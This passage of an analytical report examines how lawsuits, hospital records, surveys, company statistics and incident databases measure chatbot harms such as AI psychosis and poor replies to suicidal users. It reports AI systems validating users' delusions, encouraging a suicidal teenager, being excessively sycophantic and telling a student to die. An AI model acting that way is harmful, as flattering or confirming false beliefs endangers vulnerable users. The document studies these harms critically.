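Suppose the award would be $500,000 and a trial would cost each side $50,000. The case goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's. If both sides put that chance at 90%, the plaintiff will accept anything above $400,000 and the defendant will pay up to $500,000, so they settle. If the plaintiff puts it at 70% and the defendant at 40%, the plaintiff wants at least $300,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $250,000, so they go to court.

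Clear cases tend to settle or never get filed, so most trials are close calls. Priest and Klein predicted that as the parties' estimates become more accurate, plaintiffs will win close to half of trials, whatever share of all disputes they deserve to win. If so, the win rate at trial is very weak evidence about the disputes that never get there.

The prediction changes when one side has more at stake. About 2,000 other suits were pending when KGM's case went to trial, and a loss could make all of them more expensive. Suppose the defendant in the last example expects a loss to cost it another $5 million elsewhere. It will pay up to $2.25 million to avoid a trial it has a 40% chance of losing, and the plaintiff will gladly accept. If the defendant thinks its chance of losing is only 2%, it will pay no more than $160,000, and the case goes to trial. A company facing many similar suits should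 therefore settle the cases it thinks it might lose and fight the ones it expects to win. It can still misjudge them, as Meta and Google apparently did in Los Angeles, and a plaintiff who wants a public verdict more than money may turn down any offer.

KGM's trial was a bellwether, a test case picked by a court from many similar suits to show both sides what the rest may be worth. Often nobody has tried to make sure that a bellwether is typical, though the name suggests it is. Judges may let the parties nominate cases, and each side nominates those that favor it. In 1997 a federal appeals court reviewed a plan to try 30 of about 3,000 claims against Chevron over contaminated land, with each side choosing 15. The court refused to let the results bind the other claimants, because the trial would cover only the 15 best and 15 worst cases.

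A party may settle even a bellwether case that it chose. In the federal litigation over social media, the defendants had picked the first school-district bellwether, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. All four companies settled it before trial. In Los Angeles, a lawyer for the next two plaintiffs asked to combine their trials, and Meta's lawyer replied that they were "fundamentally different cases" (Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*). If he is right about two cases from the same group, neither can represent thousands of others.

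Jurors also see only the evidence that the judge admits. Meta and Google told KGM's jury about abuse at home that appeared in her medical records, and stressed that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. Before the next round of trials, the two sides fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. A verdict could depend on how the judge rules on that evidence. The question jurors decide is also narrow. KGM's jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her struggles, not whether the apps had created them.

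### Why the two selections do not cancel

Defenders of the courts can reply that the system expects each side to be partial. On this view, the truth emerges somewhere between the plaintiffs' account, which uses the facts most damaging to the company, and the company's, which uses the most favorable ones.

Within a single case, the adversarial process often works fairly well. When the Raines' lawyers left out the referrals to help, OpenAI included them in its own filing. Someone who reads both filings learns more about the conversations than someone who reads only one. The main gap is material neither side wants to use, such as long stretches of harmless homework help that would show how unusual the dangerous conversations were in Adam's overall use.

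Letting opposing sides each choose half of the test cases does not produce a representative sample. Suppose there are 100 lawsuits, and the chatbot was clearly responsible in 10 of them. The plaintiffs choose five test cases from those 10, and the company chooses five from the other 90. The chatbot is then responsible in half of the test cases, but in only a tenth of all the lawsuits. If it had been responsible in 90 of the 100 lawsuits, the same procedure would still have given half. The share among the test cases depends almost entirely on how the parties chose them.

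A larger problem is that both sides choose from cases that are already severe. By the time a company's lawyers look for the weakest suits, plaintiffs' lawyers have already turned away the people who lost sleep or a few hundred dollars. The company can argue that a particular death had another cause, or settle the case quietly, but neither makes the lawsuits representative of users as a whole.

The errors would cancel only if someone gained from presenting the missing cases. Companies readily mention users who came to no harm, and OpenAI opened its February statement with the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT each week. Plaintiffs present the deaths. But neither side gains from presenting a user who became somewhat more isolated over a year, because her claim is too small to interest a lawyer and the company doesn't want to publicize her.

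How much this matters depends on the question. Discovery is one of the best ways to find out whether Meta's safety staff warned their superiors, because one authentic email can answer that, however unusual the case that produced it. But an email can't show how many teenagers the product harmed unless someone at the company had measured it. Companies also have the strongest reason to settle lawsuits that could expose the most useful internal figures, as the olanzapine case shows.

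### What full logs and random test cases would add

Complete chat logs would resolve some disputes that excerpts can't. Independent researchers could mark every message in which a user expressed suicidal intent and calculate how often the replies were safe. They could also check whether replies got worse as conversations grew longer or after the company changed the model. If they did this for all 33 suits in the California proceeding, they could see whether the same failure recurred or lawyers had found a different one in each case. A judge could allow such a study under a confidentiality order that permitted only the totals to be published.

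The results would still cover only people who sued. To find out whether the failures were specific to those conversations, the researchers would also need logs from similar users who came to no harm, which the company could supply but families can't.

Drawing test cases at random would keep the parties' choices from skewing the sample. In the example with 10 strong suits out of 100, a random draw of ten would contain one strong suit on average. But about a third of the time it would contain none, and the company would seem blameless. Drawing 30 cases would reduce that risk to about 2%, but a single judge would need nearly three years to try them if each took as long as one Los Angeles case, in which jurors heard five weeks of evidence.

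The court would also have to deal with settlements. If a company can settle the most damaging cases after the draw, the ones that reach a jury are no longer a random sample. Replacing each settled case with another random one doesn't solve this, because the company can settle the damaging replacements too. The court would have to record what the evidence showed in every case it drew, including the ones that settled, and companies would often be paying to prevent such a record.

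## How common the harms are

Even a random sample of lawsuits would leave out everyone who never sued, so it couldn't show how often chatbots harm their users. To measure that, researchers have to start with a group of people or conversations they can count, then look for harm within it. Several have tried this for AI psychosis and for conversations about self-harm. Their results vary from one in 100,000 to 15%, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

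### Two searches of hospital records

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched mental health patients' notes from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and 73 remained after they read the notes. In 28 of them, chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse, and the researchers classed these cases as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI for something harmless, such as looking up recipes.

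The 28 patients are 0.013% of 215,712, or about one in 7,700. The paper's results section describes the 215,712 as everyone who received mental health care, but its discussion calls the estimate "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". If, hypothetically, only 5% of the 215,712 had such a diagnosis, the rate among them would be 0.26%, or twenty times as high. The results section is much more likely to be right, because one medical centre is very unlikely to have treated 215,712 people with psychosis in under three and a half years. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) also takes the figure to mean all mental health patients.

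The researchers then classified the chatbot's role in each case. In 18 of the 28 cases it was an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six it was the object of the delusion. It was a catalyst in only three, where it brought on new symptoms in someone previously healthy. One case fitted no category.

Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 harmless users and eight of the 28 with delusions about AI. This can be consistent with there being only three catalysts, because a first psychotic episode is often not a first mental health problem. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which may draw them to chatbots. Or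 staff may question new patients more thoroughly than those they have known for years, and so hear more about their chatbot use.

The rate is probably too low, even for this hospital, because a case counts only if somebody mentions the chatbot and a clinician writes it down. One Vanderbilt psychologist told *The New York Times* about seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). If all seven are among the 28, one clinician saw a quarter of the medical centre's recorded cases. A smaller error pushes the rate up, because Vanderbilt's clinicians began the study after noticing more such patients, and a hospital that had noticed nothing unusual would have had less reason to look.

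Researchers in Denmark ran a similar search, which Aarhus University's *New research* summarises. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings in the records of 53,974 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025. Chatbot use might have harmed the mental health of 38 patients (0.07%). The Danish definition of harm was much broader than Vanderbilt's and included eating disorders, compulsive checking and suicidal thoughts. Delusions accounted for 11 of the 38 cases, or 0.02% of all patients, which is not far from Vanderbilt's figure.

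Only 126 of the Danish patients, about one in 430, had a note containing any of the search words for any reason. Far more must have been using chatbots by mid-2025, so nearly all chatbot use went unrecorded. Staff presumably record harmful use more readily than harmless use, so harmful use would be undercounted less. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to greater awareness among staff. Publicity can therefore raise the number of cases recorded in a hospital, as it does the number of spontaneous reports.

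### A survey of friends and relatives

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, surveyed his readers for Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't reveal the topic beforehand, so people with a story to tell had no special reason to respond. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases.

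Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such contacts, for a total of 623,400. That gives one case per 8,100 people. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated the result as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

The guess of 150 contacts could easily have been wrong, so he tested it on two facts with known answers. Respondents' reports implied that 0.3% of their contacts had an identical twin, and the true figure is 0.4%. The survey put the share of Americans named Michael at 1.2%, and the true share is 1.3%. These results are good evidence that 150 is about right, but they don't show that people can spot psychosis in their friends. People know their friends' first names, but a friend can hide a delusion for months, and hidden cases make the estimate too low. Some respondents may also mistake eccentricity for psychosis, which makes the estimate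 too high.

Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions:

| Description of the person | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had other major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Had no known risk factors and picked up strange ideas, but was otherwise mostly normal | 16 |
| Had no known risk factors and became fully psychotic | 6 |
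| Did not seem psychotic | 6 |

His strict rate, which counts only the six people who became fully psychotic with no known risk factors, is one in 100,000 a year. With so few cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about one in 40,000 and one in 240,000. The strict rate also leaves out people with schizophrenia who relapsed, and a relapse can make someone lose a job or a home, so it isn't a more accurate version of the loose rate.

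### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

AI companies can examine their users' conversations directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15%, including some of the same people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, these shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

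These figures count users who seem unwell, whether or not ChatGPT contributed. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million users would have many psychotic users even if it never harmed anyone. The 0.07% figure could therefore be far too high as a measure of harm. It could also miss people who write calmly about delusions that a chatbot encourages.

The software that flags conversations also makes mistakes. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. The software finds 400 of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the rest, or about 300 people. It would then flag 700 users, or 0.07%, 300 of them wrongly. The post doesn't give the two error rates that outsiders would need to correct the figure.

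A weekly figure also can't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to 29 million, if they are different people each week. Becker's Behavioral Health reported the 0.07% as a monthly figure, an easy mistake that changes its meaning.

OpenAI has not updated these percentages in its later posts on the subject. Neither its February 2026 update nor *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), which reports better scores on tests involving self-harm, shows whether the share of users in distress has changed.

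Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counted conversations instead of users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them (one in 1,300), meaning that Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. In about one conversation in 300, the user seemed severely vulnerable, for example because of an acute crisis.

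The researchers looked separately for signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. They searched conversations with moderate potential as well as severe, so dividing 0.048% by the 0.076% rated severe doesn't give the share of severe conversations that misled someone. Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a lower bound, since a misled user may never come back to mention it.

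Either figure, however, is probably too high as an estimate of AI psychosis. The distorted beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel, and if Claude convinces a user that her ex-boyfriend still loves her, that doesn't make her psychotic. Tangermann nonetheless reported in *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", though he notes further down that the researchers measured potential harm, not confirmed harm.

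More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" that should have been "moderate" still counted as close agreement. When a category is this rare, a few such errors can change its rate a lot. The rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions in the study, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for company would probably have a higher overall rate, even if its replies were no worse.

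### What clinicians report

Surveys of clinicians give much larger percentages. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* describes an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 American psychologists. In that survey, 77% had patients who use AI, and 15% reported that patients had developed delusional thinking associated with it.

The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients. If each psychologist sees 100 patients a year and 15% of psychologists saw one such case, the rate among patients would be 0.15%, still more than ten times Vanderbilt's figure. Part of the gap may arise because "delusional thinking" covers milder problems than a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and because a survey prompts people to remember cases they never wrote down. The article is also unclear about whether the 15% refers to every psychologist in the survey or only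 to those whose patients use AI for therapy or companionship. If it is the smaller group, the rate among all patients would be lower.

A smaller survey is even harder to interpret. The Society of Digital Psychiatry received 97 responses from its members in early 2026. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes one question as asking whether members had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, and a third of those who answered it said yes. But the results table describes the same answers as encounters with people "using AI for mental-health purposes", which could include people who only asked a chatbot for breathing exercises.

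*The New York Times* heard from more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health mentions a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento who, the previous year, had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges. In two of those cases, chatbot use had intensified the person's delusions before the crime. That is about 7%, but only of people she saw because they had been charged with violent crimes.

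### Why the percentages can't be compared

Each estimate has its own population, period and definition of a case:

| Source | Figure | Percentage of | Period | What counts | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | 0.013% | Mental health patients | 3 years 4 months | Psychosis that chatbot use seems to have worsened | Too low |
| Danish study (Aarhus University) | 0.07% | Psychiatric patients | 2 years 9 months | Any possible harm to mental health | Too low |
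| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | 0.012% | Respondents' contacts | About 1 year | Signs of AI psychosis that others noticed | Could be either |
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Weekly users | 1 week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Too high for harm |
| OpenAI | 0.15% | Weekly users | 1 week | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Too high for harm |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% | Conversations | 8 days | Chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information | Too high for psychosis |
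| Psychologists' survey (Scientific American) | 15% | Psychologists | Not stated | Had patients with delusional thinking linked to AI | Far too high if read as a share of patients |

The figures for Danish patients and for ChatGPT's weekly users are both 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. The Danish figure includes eating disorders and covers almost three years. OpenAI's covers one week and includes people whose illness has nothing to do with ChatGPT.

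Bergson and colleagues compare rates with different denominators when they write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, so its closeness to OpenAI's share of messages doesn't show that the estimates agree. OpenAI's two figures describe the same signs in the same users but differ by a factor of seven, only because one counts people and the other counts messages.

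An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. In it, a million people each have ten chatbot conversations a week. Over a year, 520 of them develop delusions that the chatbot makes worse. Each episode lasts ten weeks, during which the person has 50 conversations a week. A fifth of the 520 seek help from a mental health service whose 100,000 patients all come from the same million people.

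| Way of counting | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Users in a given week | 0.01% |
| Conversations | 0.05% |
| Users over the whole year | 0.052% |
| Patients of the mental health service | 0.10% |

All four figures are correct and describe the same 520 people, but the highest is ten times the lowest. Readers therefore can't tell whether two estimates contradict each other from the numbers alone, even when the numbers match or differ by a factor of ten.

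### Conversations about self-harm

For self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the harm and the exposure separately. They wanted the number of conversations a year in which an American seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. No one publishes this number, so they estimated it from other figures.

They began with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They divided this by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots to estimate the users of all chatbots, and assumed that about 18% of those users were American. This gave 34 million American users a week at the start of 2024 and 243 million at the end of 2025. They multiplied these figures by OpenAI's 0.15% to get the number of relevant conversations each week. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated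 that the reply was poor 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Rate of poor responses | 60% | 33% |
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, after cleaning | 1 | 3 |

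On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of poor responses still rose by two-thirds because use tripled. Most of the improvement doesn't show in the yearly average. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, about four-fifths of that year's poor responses came before August.

The estimate of 4 million poor responses is far more than the six individual cases in the databases, mostly because the two count different things rather than because of under-reporting. The databases mainly record people who were physically harmed, whereas the estimate counts replies, and nobody has measured how many of those replies did lasting harm.

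Nearly every step relies on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues assume that people who use Gemini or Character.AI raise suicide as often as ChatGPT users do and get equally good replies. They apply a percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025 to all of the previous two years. They also assume each flagged user has one relevant conversation a week, which is too few for someone in a long crisis. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out many people with milder suicidal thoughts, which would also make the exposure figure too low.

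The most doubtful input is the rate of poor replies. OpenAI measured it on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The real rate in 2024 was therefore probably well below 60%, so the test rate probably inflates the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000.

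There would still be a downward trend after that correction, provided the tests exaggerated by the same factor in both years. But its size depends on which of OpenAI's results one uses. One result, a drop from 60% to 8%, is a fall of 87%. But when clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations about self-harm, they found only 52% fewer undesired answers. If that was the only improvement, and it came in October, the rate for 2025 was about a fifth lower than in 2024, rather than nearly half. The number of poor responses would then have risen about 2.4-fold.

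Mengesha and colleagues allow for some of this uncertainty by assuming that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. In their simulation, exposure rose while the rate of harm fell in 59% of runs, and both rose in 10%. In the remaining 32%, the trend was too weak to classify. The simulation doesn't account for the possibility that one of OpenAI's figures is misleading in a way that affects every step.

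The databases aren't an independent check either. The automated search of the AI Incident Database produced an estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 instances of the harm in 2025, nearly all from two entries. One of those entries was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

### What the estimates support together

The Vanderbilt study, the Danish study and Alexander's survey put psychosis or delusions linked to chatbots at between one in 4,900 and one in 8,100 of the people they covered. Some of this agreement is probably luck. Psychiatric patients should be at much higher risk than a blogger's friends, but hospital records miss many cases, and these differences may offset each other. A yearly rate of about one in 10,000 is a reasonable working figure for cases that other people notice, though it could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

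Even a rate that low would mean 90,000 cases a year if it applied to ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, or 9,000 on Alexander's strict definition. A tenth of the strict figure would still be 900 cases a year, whereas Chung and colleagues found 36 separate cases in four months of news coverage. Their remark that severe outcomes "appear rare" is therefore plausible for one user's risk, but not for the total number of cases.

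People who had seemed well before becoming psychotic made up about one case in ten both at Vanderbilt (three of 28) and in Alexander's survey (six of 60, excluding people who did not seem psychotic). Psychiatric histories appear less often in the accounts people volunteer publicly. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 32% of the 185 volunteered accounts mention previous mental illness and 6% mention previous psychosis, while 57% of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis had already been in a psychiatric hospital. A hospital sample is bound to contain more people with a psychiatric history, and some volunteers may have left theirs out. Still, anyone who knew only the volunteered accounts would probably overestimate how often chatbots are linked to psychosis in healthy people.

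None of these estimates shows how many users died, or how many of them would have died anyway. OpenAI's 0.15% covers people who may be considering suicide, and Mengesha and colleagues count poor replies. Many of the lawsuits are about suicide, but there is no estimate of how often chatbots contribute to it.

Clinics could narrow the range of estimates for psychosis by asking every new patient about chatbot use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. The count would then depend less on which clinicians think to ask, and the answers would also show how many patients use chatbots without trouble. Services for people in their first psychotic episode are the best place to start, because at a rate of one in 10,000, a survey of the general public would have to cover a million people to find 100 cases.

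Companies could report how many different people they flag in a year and how often a clinician who reads the conversation agrees with the flag. They could also have clinicians grade the replies in a random sample of real conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues could then replace the 60% with a rate from ordinary use.

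## Which kinds of failure are recorded

Public cases could be a good guide to what goes wrong with AI even if they are a poor guide to how often it does harm. One transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicidal user proves that this can happen. But people also use the cases to judge which failures are most common, and that judgment depends on who found each case and how they had to describe it. American lawyers supplied much of the description of the chatbot cases.

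### Why lawsuits describe failures as design defects

Besides a client with large damages, a lawyer needs a legal theory, and anyone who sues a technology company over words on a screen faces two defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech. If a chatbot's words come from the company and not from another user, Section 230 is less likely to apply, but the company can then argue that the words are protected speech. Suing over something other than words, such as a missing age check, is safer.

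Megan Garcia's lawyers took this approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), the complaint over her son's death. They call Character.AI an "information content provider", the statute's term for whoever creates the content, and say its app doesn't work by exchanging other people's content. They claim that the app's design is defective and that the company failed to warn children and parents of the danger. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes outside lawyers who wrote that the complaint "pulls from the product liability tort playbook".

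The Section 230 defence may not apply to chatbots. No American court had ruled by October 2025 on whether the law covers AI-generated content, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026). This uncertainty alone influenced how lawyers wrote.

They could also copy the approach of plaintiffs in the social media cases. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes how those plaintiffs challenged endless feeds, push notifications and missing parental controls rather than the posts themselves. The judge in KGM's case accepted this distinction, holding that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish but not decisions about design, as *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) explains.

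The ruling on Garcia's complaint shows how much depends on the wording of a claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims proceed. At that stage, she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She also noted that courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products, and cited failed claims over a violent video game and Dungeons & Dragons books. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims arose from defects in the app, not from the ideas or expressions in it.

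Conway classed the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems, the characters' human mannerisms and the users' inability to filter out indecent material as design. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She did not find that the app was defective, because a judge at this stage must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

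In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in it "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. If he is right, lawyers can describe many failures either way, and they will choose "design" because a design claim is more likely to survive a motion to dismiss. The number of complaints about design defects would then be a poor measure of how many failures began with a design decision.

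Word choice also affects which remedy seems obvious. In his last messages, Garcia's son told a character that he could come home to her, and the character urged him to. An engineer might suspect that the model stayed in its role and failed to detect that he meant suicide. An age check would have kept a 14-year-old out of that conversation, but it would not protect a suicidal adult who wrote the same words.

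Hilbert defends the focus on human decisions. He argues that courts can trace responsibility through people's choices about what a model is trained to optimise, which data it learns from and who gets to use it, even though engineers can't predict the model's words. This may work well for assigning blame, but it is less useful for diagnosing failures, because knowing that somebody chose the training data doesn't show whether the data, the later training or the app's instructions produced a particular reply.

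### How the legal wording spreads

After the ruling, one of Garcia's lawyers accused the companies of "marketing a defective product" in a statement that the Center for Humane Technology published. Harrison Dupré, in *Judge Slaps Down Attempt to Throw Out Lawsuit*, printed the sentence directly below her headline. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called it a novel case about what counts as a "design defect" in a consumer AI product. Both articles were accurate, but readers who knew the case only from such coverage would naturally think it was about a faulty product.

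Similar wording appears in research. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned one main failure to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. They labeled the case of Garcia's son "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". In the first sentence of the complaint, the lawyers accuse developers of deliberately giving AI "anthropomorphic qualities" that blur fiction and reality. The coders may well have reached the label independently, because psychologists worried about human-like machines long before the lawsuit. Still, their category closely matches the lawyers' theory, and the list of 14 failures that Li and colleagues used a year earlier had no equivalent.

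Lawyers in another legal system might label the same failure differently. *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026) contrasts American design-defect suits with Indian consumer law, which tends to focus on how a company contracted with its customers and how the product performed. An Indian lawyer with the same transcript might therefore call the failure a deficient service rather than a design defect.

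### What two samples of incidents found

Li and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both read public reports and sorted the failures into types, but their results look very different:

| | Li and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 499 involving generative AI | 1,331 involving children and any kind of AI |
| Main source | AI Incident Database and AIAAIC | OECD monitor (86%) |
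| Failures recorded per incident | As many as applied | One |
| Malicious use | 198 (40%) | 228 (17%) |
| False statements (hallucination) | 56 (11%) | 47 (4%) |
| Breach of contextual norms | 36 (7%) | 398 (30%) |
| Overreliance or misleading human-like design | No such category | 146 (11%) |

Some of the differences are real, since children's incidents include school surveillance systems and video recommendations as well as chatbots. Others come from the definitions. Li and colleagues use "contextual norms" for replies that fail to meet a user's expectations, such as gibberish, and class this as a failure of development. Jiao and colleagues use almost the same term for using AI in settings where it violates expectations about safety or age, and class this as a failure of deployment. Because the two rows describe different problems, comparing them would give the false impression that a single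 problem is four times as common in cases involving children.

Sexual images raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues include non-consensual sexualisation in their definition of malicious use. Jiao and colleagues found 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, a third of their sample. They classed the main failure as malicious use in 100 of these incidents and as a breach of contextual norms in 138. Not all of the incidents involved someone making fake images, but judging by these figures, the same act could count as malicious use in one study and as poor deployment in the other.

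The choice of failure type matters more because only one can be recorded per incident. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues recorded a reliability failure, though they note that no human checked the alert before the police responded. Another coder could reasonably have recorded poor oversight. The coders' agreement on failure types was 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional.

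They nonetheless conclude that harm to children is "overwhelmingly sociotechnical", meaning that it comes mostly from how people deploy, govern and misuse AI. The counts are consistent with this, with 779 incidents attributed to failures of deployment and oversight, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures of the model and 59 to privacy failures. But a reporter can see that a companion app accepts 13-year-olds without seeing the training flaw that makes its safeguards weaken after 200 messages. If deployment failures are four times as likely as technical ones to be visible from outside, a ratio nobody has measured, the two could be equally common.

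Li and colleagues also argue that companies have little incentive, and often no duty, to publicise the problems they find while building and testing a model. Only 13 of the 499 incidents involved a failure of safety guardrails, which could mean that guardrails rarely fail or that outsiders don't usually hear about the failures.

Empty categories are just as hard to interpret. Jiao and colleagues used a codebook with a category for desensitisation, in which children become used to disturbing material. No incident fell into it, but such a gradual harm would rarely make the news even if it were common. The sample also contains no accounts from children themselves, because every incident came through an adult such as a reporter, litigant or regulator.

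### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings can be compared with news reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. For 1,901 of them, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings into the same 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

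In half of the incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk. Filings covered 67% of system failures, in which AI makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company mentioned that kind of risk in its filings both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, but the filings mentioned no comparable risk. Google can lose customers if its chatbot abuses them, but it loses little when Turkish outlets lose readers.

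Someone who relied on the filings would therefore think that AI harms come mostly from malfunctions. System failures make up 42% of the 1,901 incidents but about 56% of those whose type of risk was disclosed, while the share of social system harms is 9% in the full set and 0.4% in the disclosed group. The 42% and 9% come from news coverage, so they aren't the true shares either.

The filings can also change for reasons unrelated to the failures. The share of incidents whose type of risk went undisclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies began to mention many more AI risks after ChatGPT appeared. Many filings contain a general warning that AI may produce inaccurate output, and this counted as a match even if the company admitted nothing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). The study also leaves out OpenAI, which was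 linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

### Samples of people who came forward

Two studies began with people who said a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them. The studies' material is much richer than a news summary, but both relied heavily on the Human Line Project, the support group that Allan Brooks has helped run.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* draws on accounts submitted through a form on the group's website from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 185 usable accounts, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of the accounts. The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102, was a belief that the AI was conscious. But the form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had described the AI as "conscious,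 alive, or a real person". It had no such question about religion or scientific discoveries, which came up less often. The study can show that some people develop this belief, but its ranking of themes may partly reflect the questions on the form.

The form also helps explain why only 32% of the accounts mention earlier mental illness. None of the 13 questions on the second-hand form asked about it, and only 9% of second-hand accounts mention it, compared with 55% of accounts from people describing their own experience. The 32% figure is therefore probably too low.

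The reported timing of the harms also depends on how people were found. Most of the 86 accounts with a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. The researchers note the growing number of users and OpenAI's admission in April 2025 that an update had made its model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with and flatter users. A simpler explanation for part of the cluster may be that the form opened in August and attracted people whose trouble had started that spring or summer.

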